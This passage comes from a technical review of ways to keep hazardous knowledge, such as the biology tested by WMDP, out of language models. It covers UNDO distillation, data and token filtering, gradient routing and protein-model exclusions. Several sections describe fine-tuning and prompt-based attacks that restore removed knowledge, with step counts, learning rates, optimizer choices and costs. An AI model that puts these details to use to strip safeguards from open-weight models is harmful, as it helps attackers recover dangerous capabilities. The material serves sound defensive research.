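The mixing parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each weight to replace. N is random noise of the size normally used to initialize a network, and β scales it. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when α is 0, and from random weights, as in Unlearn-and-Distill, when α and β are both 1.

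Suppose that one weight in the teacher is 0.050 and the random number drawn for it is −0.030. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the student's weight is

0.4 × 0.050 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.030) = 0.0200 − 0.0018 = 0.0182

Nearly all the change comes from shrinking the old weight to 40% of its size, and the noise adds little. The larger model described below uses α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks the weight to 0.0375 and adds no noise.

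Lee and colleagues varied both parameters and found that α mattered far more than β. A higher α improved robustness, but the student usually needed more distillation to recover. Noise helped when α was only 0.1. At most other values of α, the choice of β made little difference, and less noise than usual often worked as well or better. The student recovered faster when they added all the noise at once than when they added it over several rounds, though they did not test this thoroughly.

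### What the robustness costs

The main experiments fixed β at 0.1 and varied α from 0.1 to 0.8, with a maximum entropy teacher. Distillation stopped when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained ability, or after one pass through the pretraining data. The measure of robustness places the student between its teacher and the filtered model:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_teacher) / (P_filtered − P_teacher)

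Each P is performance on the forget topic after the attack. For example, if the attack raises accuracy on multiplication to 80% for the teacher, 50% for the filtered model and 65% for the UNDO student, robustness is (65 − 80) / (50 − 80), or 50%.

In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and an α of 0.2 already slowed relearning noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 to improve meaningfully. At an α of 0.6, the students needed training on about 35% of the pretraining text in the language experiment and 20% in arithmetic. Getting halfway to the filtered model's robustness took around 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. One critic had hoped for nearly full robustness at 1% of that compute and called the actual figure "brutally expensive". The team replied that no such trade-off had existed before, and that the percentages from these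 small models don't reliably predict how much compute a large developer would need.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness. Lee and colleagues say it used 60 to 80% of the filtered model's compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Filtering requires sorting all of the data, while UNDO needs labels only for the short unlearning phase.

Both figures need some qualification. The published settings for unlearning Korean allow up to 100 steps of four passages, each at most 2,048 tokens long. If every passage were that long, they would total 0.04% of the 2 billion pretraining tokens, which is still very little text to label.

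The compute figure counts training steps, so it leaves out the extra computation of running the teacher at each distillation step. By the usual estimate, this adds a third to the compute per step when teacher and student are the same size, so 60% of the steps takes 80% of the compute, and 80% of the steps takes slightly more than 100%. In the language experiment, smaller batches offset this, since each distillation step used 240 passages and each pretraining step used 400. The stopping rule also favours UNDO, because the student could stop at 95% of its teacher's performance while the filtered model completed its full training run.

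The team was surprised that distillation needed nearly as many steps as pretraining. One possible reason is that the original models were trained only briefly. Another is that the experiments left the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax, at 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities and might let the student learn faster.

Raising the temperature could also undermine the unlearning. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained small networks to memorize a set of examples, then distilled them into students using only some of those examples. At higher temperatures, the students needed less data to match their teachers but also recovered more of the memorized examples they had never seen. The teachers had not gone through unlearning, so this result doesn't prove that a higher temperature would bring suppressed knowledge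 back, but it is a reason to test the temperature.

Many developers distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If a developer already plans to do this, unlearning the large model first adds little to the cost. The developer could also use an UNDO run with a low α, which takes less compute, to test whether a teacher is good enough before starting full distillation.

### UNDO, SAM and RepNoise under the same attack

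Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with SAM and RepNoise on the language and arithmetic tasks. They ran UNDO with an α of 0.6 and tried eight settings each for SAM and RepNoise. All three started from maximum entropy unlearning. The comparison also included UNDIAL, which uses distillation for unlearning but doesn't damage the weights first.

Before the attack, even plain GradDiff and maximum entropy suppressed the forget topic with little loss of retained abilities, but they lost much of that advantage within 40 steps of relearning. SAM and RepNoise also weakened considerably as the attack grew stronger. After 500 steps, UNDO still had the best combination of low forget performance and high retain performance, and came close to the filtered model.

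The 500-step attack used about 8 million tokens of Korean text, far more than the few dozen examples in the original tests of SAM, so it is good evidence that UNDO's resistance lasts longer. But UNDO also used much more compute. SAM and RepNoise are short fine-tuning runs, while UNDO at this setting required training on a fifth to a third of the pretraining text. The experiment doesn't show how the methods would compare with equal compute, which is what a developer with a small budget needs to know.

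### The test on hazardous knowledge

The test on WMDP comes closest to that case. It used Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights that Google had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. Unlearning with the original WMDP texts was difficult, particularly in biology. The researchers suspected that the forget and retain texts differed in so many irrelevant ways that a model could distinguish them without losing the knowledge. They therefore used another language model to turn the texts into questions and answers for unlearning.

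They unlearned biology or cybersecurity with maximum entropy or RMU, then applied UNDO with α at 0.25 and β at 0. Distillation used 300 million tokens, of which 35% came from educational web pages, 35% from Wikipedia articles, and the rest mostly from synthetic conversations. Each run took around seven hours on one H200 graphics card.

Lee and colleagues describe seven relearning attacks, although their list of configurations has eight entries. The attacks differed in several ways:

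- The text was the original WMDP material, the questions and answers, or a mixture that was half Wikipedia.
- The passages were up to 256 or 1,024 tokens long.
- Some attackers shrank the model's weights by 5% before fine-tuning, using the UNDO formula.

The team also varied the learning rate and kept the most effective attack against each method. Trying several attacks mattered because RepNoise held up well against some but was much more vulnerable when the attacker shrank the weights first. The team left TAR out of the comparison because they could not find settings that kept its general performance at a reasonable level.

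Averaged over four seeds, UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and both unlearning methods, but it also lowered general knowledge by about 5 points on MMLU. Given that loss, UNDO did about as well as the other methods, whereas it clearly beat them on Korean and arithmetic.

The paper attributes this to too little distillation. The 300 million tokens were 0.015% of what Gemma-2-2B had been trained on in pretraining. With so little text, the student could not recover from heavier damage, and at an α of 0.6 it scored at chance level on MMLU. Training on 20% of the pretraining data, as the arithmetic student did, would have taken 400 billion tokens, over 1,300 times as many. The team also had no access to the original pretraining text, which might have covered the model's abilities better than the substitute did.

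This explanation fits the small-model results, where robustness and the amount of text needed for repair both rose with α, but it has not been tested on a model of this size. The WMDP experiment did not include a student with random weights, so there is no direct evidence that full distillation removes hazardous knowledge from a model that learned it among trillions of tokens of other text. No independent team appears to have replicated these results or tried UNDO on a larger model.

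### Is the teacher only a filter?

In an online discussion of the paper, one researcher questioned whether the unlearned teacher is needed. In his view, an RMU model roughly produces noise when the text looks harmful and otherwise predicts as before. A student that learns from it gets useful targets on harmless text and useless ones on harmful text, so the teacher acts as a hidden data filter. A developer could instead train a classifier on the same small set of labelled examples and have the student skip whatever the classifier flags. Distillation would then lose its labelling advantage over filtering, because the classifier could label the rest of the data. The classifier might also need very little extra compute as a small addition to the teacher, which already has to process all the text.

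Members of the team gave two main replies. The first is that a filter doesn't stop the teacher's predictions on harmless text from revealing unwanted information. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities and the developer wants the student to learn about only one. A filter can remove every sentence about the other. But when the teacher is given a harmless sentence that begins "The company's data centre is in", it will still give both cities a high probability, and the student will learn both. Unlearning changes the teacher's predictions, so it can remove the unwanted city from this one too.

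There is limited evidence for this leak. In another preliminary experiment with children's stories, the team filtered the forget topic out of the distillation text but kept an ordinary teacher, and the student still performed well on the topic. The same procedure did work for Korean and English. Behrens and Zdeborová show the effect more cleanly in an experiment where a small transformer memorized 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic without learning the general rule. Students trained on its high-temperature predictions for enough of those sums answered all the remaining memorized ones correctly. They did no better than the teacher on sums it had never seen, so they had not learned the rule.

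The team's second reply was that a developer can test an unlearned teacher, correct it and test it again before distillation, but can learn how well a filter worked only after training a model on the filtered text. Harmful abilities may also come from combinations of documents that are individually harmless, so no filter would flag them. The critic answered that testing a teacher's behaviour reveals less than it seems to, because ordinary unlearning is shallow. A teacher can fail every question about a weapon and still predict the relevant pretraining text well. The developer would therefore have to check the teacher's predictions on that text, which is much the same work as checking a classifier.

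Neither side had tested the central claim that an RMU teacher's predictions on harmless text are the same as the original model's. The critic was only about 60% confident in it, and the team expected small differences on harmless text to matter. A direct test would distil two students from the same original model, one through an unlearned teacher and one through a classifier, and attack both.

The leak also affects only the version of the proposal that keeps a teacher, since a developer can instead use the classifier to clean the data for ordinary pretraining. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), 1.8-billion-parameter models pretrained this way withstood between 1.5 and 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as an RMU model, depending on how the filter worked. Distillation is then worth using only if it costs less or removes knowledge that the filter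 misses.

The critic also proposed applying unlearning losses during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER* with medical knowledge. They filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the pretraining text, and then took one step of gradient ascent on some of them after every 50 steps of ordinary training. To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model pretrained without filtering. With 113 million weights, this took 390,000 tokens for the model trained with gradient ascent, compared with 130,000 for filtering alone. With about 1 billion weights, it took 2.09 million, compared with 100,000.

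A model can therefore resist relearning for longer than a filtered model. But the filtered models in this experiment were easy to beat. Training on 100,000 tokens was enough to close their gap with an unfiltered model, so the filter had probably left much medical knowledge in place. The strongest model withstood 2.09 million tokens, which is still only about a quarter of what Lee and colleagues allowed the attacker in their Korean experiment.

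## Filtering the training data and confining knowledge to removable weights

So far, this report has used the filtered model as a standard of comparison. A developer who has not yet trained a model can also build a filtered one and release it. The developer then needs to know how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to teach the model the missing topic, and whether documents the filter missed would reduce that amount.

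### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio tests. Their filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist. Another language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further checks.
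2. A classifier. ModernBERT-Large, a small model suited to sorting text, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The developer removes those above a chosen threshold.

A simple word search cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents, so the classifier only had to check the rest, which took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs.

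Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final stage called annealing, on 50 billion tokens of instructions and specialist text. For both filtered models, the team filtered the web text using only the blocklist, a word search, and removed every document it caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The two models differed in how the team filtered the annealing text. For the strongly filtered model, they again used only the blocklist and removed 9.36% of the annealing documents. For the weakly filtered model, they added the classifier, which kept harmless biology documents that the blocklist had caught, and removed 4.96% of the annealing text.

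The blocklist came from the benchmark's forget set, so this filter matched the test unusually well. A developer who wants to remove a topic with no such document set would have to assemble one first.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that WMDP-Bio is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They made two stricter tests. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options.

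Before any attack, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model on the first test and at chance on the second. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on forget text, lowered the score on the first test further. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, they had trained the models only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model.

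### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The main attack fine-tuned each model for two passes through the biology forget set, a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. Two of the four runs used full fine-tuning and two used LoRA. The filtered models were compared with two versions of the unfiltered model, one given circuit breaking alone and the other given circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its activations to draw out the unwanted behaviour.

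The filtered models resisted fine-tuning best, and O'Brien and colleagues report that they did so more than ten times better than circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The Wikipedia result is the clearest sign that the filtered models had no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to recover.

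The filtered models resisted attacks on their activations less well than attacks on their weights. Disturbing the activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, though the version with latent adversarial training resisted it better. The attack did not work when the model had to judge each answer separately, so the team suspects that it had taught the models tricks for multiple-choice questions rather than biology.

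The fine-tuning results are averages over the four runs, not worst cases, and every run used a learning rate of 2e-5. O'Brien and colleagues say they tuned their attacks as well as they could and that stronger ones probably exist. A later attack in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) worked much faster on the strongly filtered model.

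The attack is also cheap. O'Brien and colleagues ran all four versions in about 17 hours on two H200 graphics cards. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single run costs about $50. A run uses less than 0.06% as many tokens as the model's original training.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That argument is stronger for truly dangerous knowledge than for the proxy they tested, because the biology forget set consists of published papers. An attacker would need the skill to choose the right papers but no access to secrets.

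### Answers supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when it appears in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

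A model with both filtering and circuit breaking did resist answering, even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also resisted prompts with 16 worked examples and attacks that disturbed the model's activations better than filtering alone, and it may have resisted fine-tuning slightly better.

No model withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer. This is probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, as it did when used alone, and leaves a filtered model that can still use information in its prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking defend against different attacks, but an attacker with the weights can carry out both.

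O'Brien and colleagues argue that attackers gain little by supplying text to the model, because anyone who can find the text can also read it. This is true for looking up facts, but less so when the model can do more with a technical paper than its user can.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the forget set with errors, subtle in one version and obvious in the other, and mixed the results into the annealing text. The models then seemed to learn the real material slightly more slowly under attack, but their scores before the attack often rose. The team suspects that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Raising the loss on the removed documents, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medical text, has worked better than replacing them with false ones.

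### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They therefore filter individual tokens, with medicine as the topic to forget and biology as the closest topic to keep.

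To label the tokens, they first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features, and found 600 features in Gemma 2 9B that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that it covers "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Doing this for all the pretraining text would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. It uses the text on both sides of each token because it needs that context to tell a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer.

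Training can use the labels in two ways. *Loss masking* keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering harmed biology knowledge less than document filtering did. Filtering also became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

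These figures describe the models before an attack. To measure resistance, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers, using whichever learning rate worked fastest, until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. For models with 1.8 billion weights, this took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after removal. With every method, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, but this share fell fastest for RMU. The advantage of filtering over unlearning therefore grew with model size.

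Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison with the same forget topic and a similar attack, and token filtering did much worse. They applied RMU to models trained on document-filtered data. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered one.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering (removal) | Document filtering + RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 |
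| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 |

Removal withstood a little over twice as much fine-tuning as document filtering in the largest of these models, and almost nine times as much in Rathi and Radford's largest model. The difference in model size may explain some of this gap, since removal's advantage increased as the models grew. Glarou and Jaggi also fixed the share of tokens to filter at 15 or 20%, whereas Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that gave their classifier the best balance of errors. No experiment has separated these causes, so the factor of 13 should not serve as a general estimate.

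Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on their two largest models and tested them on medical questions. By the end, their own method, gradient ascent during pretraining, no longer had an advantage over token filtering.

Both studies measure relearning against the unfiltered model, which may also be too easy a target. That model has had no fine-tuning on medical papers, so an attacked model can catch up partly by learning how journal articles are written, without learning much medicine. Running the same attack on the unfiltered model would show how large this effect is.

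### Errors in the labels

Token filtering depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to remove nearly all the medical text, along with a good deal of harmless text. In models of up to 521 million weights, lowering the threshold improved the separation between medical and other knowledge as the models grew, because larger models could learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text. It also made every model somewhat worse overall.

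Coarse labels did less harm than random errors. When Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, the resulting filters were only slightly worse. A larger token classifier trained on a small classifier's imperfect labels could also outperform the small one, but a larger document classifier could not.

### Why filtering suits knowledge better than propensities

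Filtering has worked poorly for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the pretraining data and then gave the models safety training. Some of these models were easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from one of the studies, filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning, and prompts containing examples of bad behaviour still elicited it.

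They suggest that the difference lies in what the model needs to learn. A precise laboratory fact appears in few documents, and a model that has read none of them is unlikely to guess it. Being rude, or going along with a harmful request, takes no special knowledge. A model can insult someone with words it learned from novels and news reports, so no small set of documents contains the ability, and the model has very little left to learn from fine-tuning.

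The toxicity studies had drawn a broader conclusion, that a model must know bad material to avoid it. If that were also true of knowledge, it would be hard to train filtered models to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their largest models to refuse medical questions but answer everyday requests. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of everyday requests. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as medical questions.

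Their explanation is that refusing medical questions only requires the model to notice unfamiliar text, whereas recognising toxicity is harder because the words are familiar and only their use is objectionable. As this explanation would predict, they also found that filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wants a model to discuss one and refuse the other would need a different method.

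O'Brien and colleagues offer the distinction between knowledge and propensities as a hypothesis. The results so far fit it, but they come from different models, filters and tests.

### Routing a topic into weights that can be deleted

Filtering requires a decision about every document before training starts. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors are unavoidable at this scale. It reports that the Deep Ignorance project's hazardous-biology classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

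*Gradient routing*, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, takes a different approach. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the forget topic, steers what the model learns about that topic into it during pretraining, and deletes that part at the end. Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves some of the attention heads and some of the units in the feed-forward layers. The rest of the network holds everything else. The training program treats each piece of text according to its label:

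| Label | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Forget topic | all | reserved weights only |
| Safe | all except the reserved weights, which count as zero | the rest of the network |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

The training in the first row keeps the forget topic out of the main network. The training in the second row teaches the main network to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them does little harm. Most of the text can get ordinary training, as in the third row. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights by setting them to zero.

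The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations. Gradients pass backward from the output, so a block at one layer also changes the updates to weights in earlier layers, including weights that the text should train. The original version also let forget text update some weights outside the reserved part. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, SGTM removed more of the forget topic than the original version did and preserved more of the model's other abilities.

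### How fast an SGTM model relearns

For the main test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens. SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. One comparison model used a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles. Another used a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

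They then fine-tuned every weight on an even mixture of biology and other articles until the model predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Steps to match the unfiltered model | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The pretraining data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The attacker therefore needed about two thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model was trained on, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch. For RMU, the figure was a tenth. The difference from the 100,000 tokens in the medical experiments probably has a lot to do with the choice of text. Here the attack used the same kind of writing as pretraining, so the model could not improve just by learning a new style.

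SGTM's lead over the weak filter is only 25 steps, and part of it may come from SGTM's slightly poorer general ability. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a filtered model early, at the same general ability as the SGTM model, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages. SGTM therefore matches filtering under this attack but does not clearly beat it. SGTM also slows training by about 5%.

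### Tolerance of mislabelled text

The case for SGTM rests more on how it performs when labels are wrong. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, where they knew every story's correct label. Spanish was the forget topic, and they moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data.

With filtering, even a few missed stories were enough to teach the model a good deal of Spanish. With SGTM, the model's Spanish improved much more slowly as the share grew. To put a number on this, the researchers asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to reach the same level:

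leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need / unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model read

In one run, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the largest SGTM model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more.

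What the model learns from unlabelled Spanish stories goes into the reserved weights because the labelled stories have already made those weights good at Spanish. An unlabelled Spanish story therefore produces the largest gradient in those weights, so they change most and become even better at Spanish. Gradient measurements only partly support this explanation. The reserved weights received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, but the main network received updates of similar size from both. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of those updates matters more than their size.

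Spanish and English are easy to separate, so this result may not carry over to topics that are harder to separate. The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic, because articles on other subjects contain some biology. In that experiment, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter at any level of general ability.

These models are far too small to answer the questions in WMDP, so all the evidence comes from how well they predict text. Shilov and colleagues also expect an SGTM model to use dangerous facts supplied in its prompt, as filtered models do.

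A practical advantage is that a single training run produces two models, so the developer can give trusted users the complete network and publish only the version without the reserved weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies this idea using a core model and a separate part for each topic. According to Maiwald and colleagues, it found that among language models of up to 5 billion weights, larger ones lost more of their ability on the forget topic after removal.

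### Biological models with excluded data

Some developers of open biological models, which are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text, already rely on filtering. Evo 2's developers, for example, trained it on DNA from all forms of life but left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this exclusion holds up in the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2. After less than one hour of fine-tuning on a single graphics card, the model predicted sequences from a viral species it had not seen about as well as harmless sequences of a kind it had trained on. This worked only when the fine-tuning data included close relatives of the unseen species. When the researchers held out a whole genus, the next larger grouping,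 much longer fine-tuning brought a modest improvement in one of two cases and no significant improvement in the other.

They also tested how well the model ranked the effects of mutations. The correlation between its rankings and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect ranking, rose from 0.03 to 0.16 after about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one graphics card. That is still low, but it approaches the score of a protein model trained without any exclusion. A simple predictor trained on Evo 2's activations reached comparable scores without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, so the exclusion had not kept out all the relevant information.

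Nobody has published an Evo 2 trained on the complete data, so these tests cannot show how much the exclusion took away or how much of that came back. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training models both with and without viral proteins. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Removing all viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins.

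Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance at every model size, though the models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins. It always took less than half a percent as many tokens as pretraining, and it cost at most $79 for the largest model. That cost excludes the work of finding suitable sequences, but Maiwald and colleagues note that most are public. They trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have made the filter more effective.

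They conclude that filtering must be combined with control over access to the models or the data. Their results give some support to controlling data, since a model that had not seen a family of viruses learned little about it from other families. Controlling viral data would still give incomplete protection, because fine-tuning on non-viral proteins alone also recovered part of one of the lost abilities.

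Recovery took three to six times as much fine-tuning in protein models with 3 billion weights as in those with 650 million, and it also took more tokens as a share of pretraining. This seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, who found that larger language models recovered with a smaller share of their pretraining compute. The disagreement comes partly from how much data the models trained on. The protein models all trained on the same amount, but larger language models usually train on more text, so even a constant amount of fine-tuning becomes a smaller share of pretraining. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the tokens needed to undo document filtering fell by less than a quarter while the pretraining text grew ninefold.

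Larger models learn faster from each fine-tuning step, but filtering also leaves them further behind the unfiltered model. In the protein models, the second effect was stronger. Rathi and Radford warn that the balance could shift in very capable language models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses.

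## Comparing the methods under the same attack

Most results in earlier sections come from attacks that used different data, thresholds and step limits, so nobody can rank the methods by them. Rosati and colleagues made the broadest comparison under a single attack, testing ten defended models that other researchers or members of their own team had already published.

### Steps to 60% on WMDP-Bio

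The attack trains all of the model's weights on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions with their answers and tests the model on 255 others. It runs for at most 510 steps of six questions each, which is three passes through the training questions. A run ends early if the model scores above 60% or if its perplexity on Wikipedia text doubles. The team counts a doubling in perplexity as a success for the defence because the model is then broken.

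The table shows the average number of steps over three seeds. An entry of ">510" means no run passed 60%. The last column shows each figure at a learning rate of 1e-5 divided by the original model's 20 steps.

| Model | Score before attack | 1e-6 | 5e-6 | 8e-6 | 1e-5 | 3e-5 | Ratio at 1e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Llama-3.1-8B) | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 | 1.2 |
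| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 | 1.2 |
| RMU | 25.9% | >510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 1.5 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | >510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 1.5 |
| NPO | 28.2% | >510 | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 | 2.0 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | >510 | 63 | 43 | 40 | 30 | 2.0 |
| NPO + SAM | 27.5% | >510 | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 | 2.2 |
| TAR | 29.0% | >510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 | 3.3 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | >510 | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 3.5 |
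| Strongly filtered model | 40.8% | – | – | – | >510 | 126 | >25 |

At 1e-5, an attacker needs at most 3.5 times as many steps after unlearning as with the original model. A model's score before the attack doesn't predict how long relearning takes. Of the ten models, ELM has the lowest starting score but relearns fastest, and the filtered model has the highest but takes longest to relearn.

An attacker can choose the learning rate, so each model's quickest result matters more than its result at any single rate. The original model needs 10 steps at its quickest rate, ELM 20, circuit breaking and RMU 23, RepNoise and SimNPO 30, NPO 40, NPO with SAM 43, GradDiff 50, TAR 66 and the filtered model 126. This comparison moves TAR above GradDiff and reduces the filtered model's lead over TAR to less than a factor of two. A tester using only 1e-6 would have ranked RepNoise above NPO, because RepNoise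 ended at 46.8% and NPO at 50.6%, but at 1e-5 RepNoise passes 60% sooner than NPO.

Many of the gaps are also too small to mean anything. The numbers are consistent with one test every ten steps, so with three seeds the smallest possible difference between two averages is about three steps. NPO with SAM beats plain NPO by that much at 1e-5, which means that one run passed one test later.

The same paper contains repeat runs for some of the models, and these show how much the seed matters:

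- GradDiff at 5e-6 took 126 steps instead of 223, which is level with TAR.
- ELM at 3e-5 took 33 steps instead of 20, with a spread of 23.
- The original model at 3e-5 took 16 steps instead of 10. Using this figure lowers TAR's ratio at that rate from 6.6 to about 4.

The table supports a coarse ranking. ELM, circuit breaking, RMU and RepNoise fail first, the NPO variants last slightly longer, and TAR and GradDiff last longest among the methods applied after pretraining.

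The choice of optimizer can matter more than the choice of method. The figures above are for AdamW. Rosati and colleagues also attacked the ELM model, in what appears to be the same task, with three less common optimizers at three learning rates each. At their best rates, Sophia needed 36 steps, AdaHessian 60 and Muon 316. Testing with Muon alone would have made ELM look about 15 times as robust as it does under AdamW.

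The ratios are less exact than they look because every count includes the time a model takes to learn to answer in this format. The original model scores only 48.2% before the attack, so even it has to improve by 12 points to pass. Other teams measured about 70% for the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, presumably because they presented or scored the questions differently.

The base models may also differ. The paper describes them all as versions of Llama, but the NPO, SimNPO and SAM models appear to come from Fan and colleagues, who unlearned biology from Zephyr-7B. If so, the right denominator for those three rows is Zephyr's step count, which the table doesn't include.

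### Why the filtered model gave way in 126 steps

O'Brien and colleagues, who built the filtered model, reported that it resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Here it passed 60% in 126. The two attacks differ in almost every setting:

| Setting | Rosati and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack text | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions with answers | 24,453 scientific documents |
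| Learning rate | 1e-5 and 3e-5 | 2e-5 |
| Batch | 6 questions | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens |
| Length | up to 510 steps | about 10,000 steps |
| Test | 255 other WMDP-Bio questions | stricter versions of WMDP-Bio that remove or hide clues in the options |
| Measure | first score above 60% | average score during the attack |

The learning rate clearly matters. At 1e-5, three passes through the questions raised the filtered model's score only from 40.8% to 47.6%. At 3e-5, the score passed 60% after about 756 questions, less than one pass. But the longer attack used a rate between these two, 2e-5, and ran for about 20 times as many steps as the shorter one allowed, so a slightly lower rate is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

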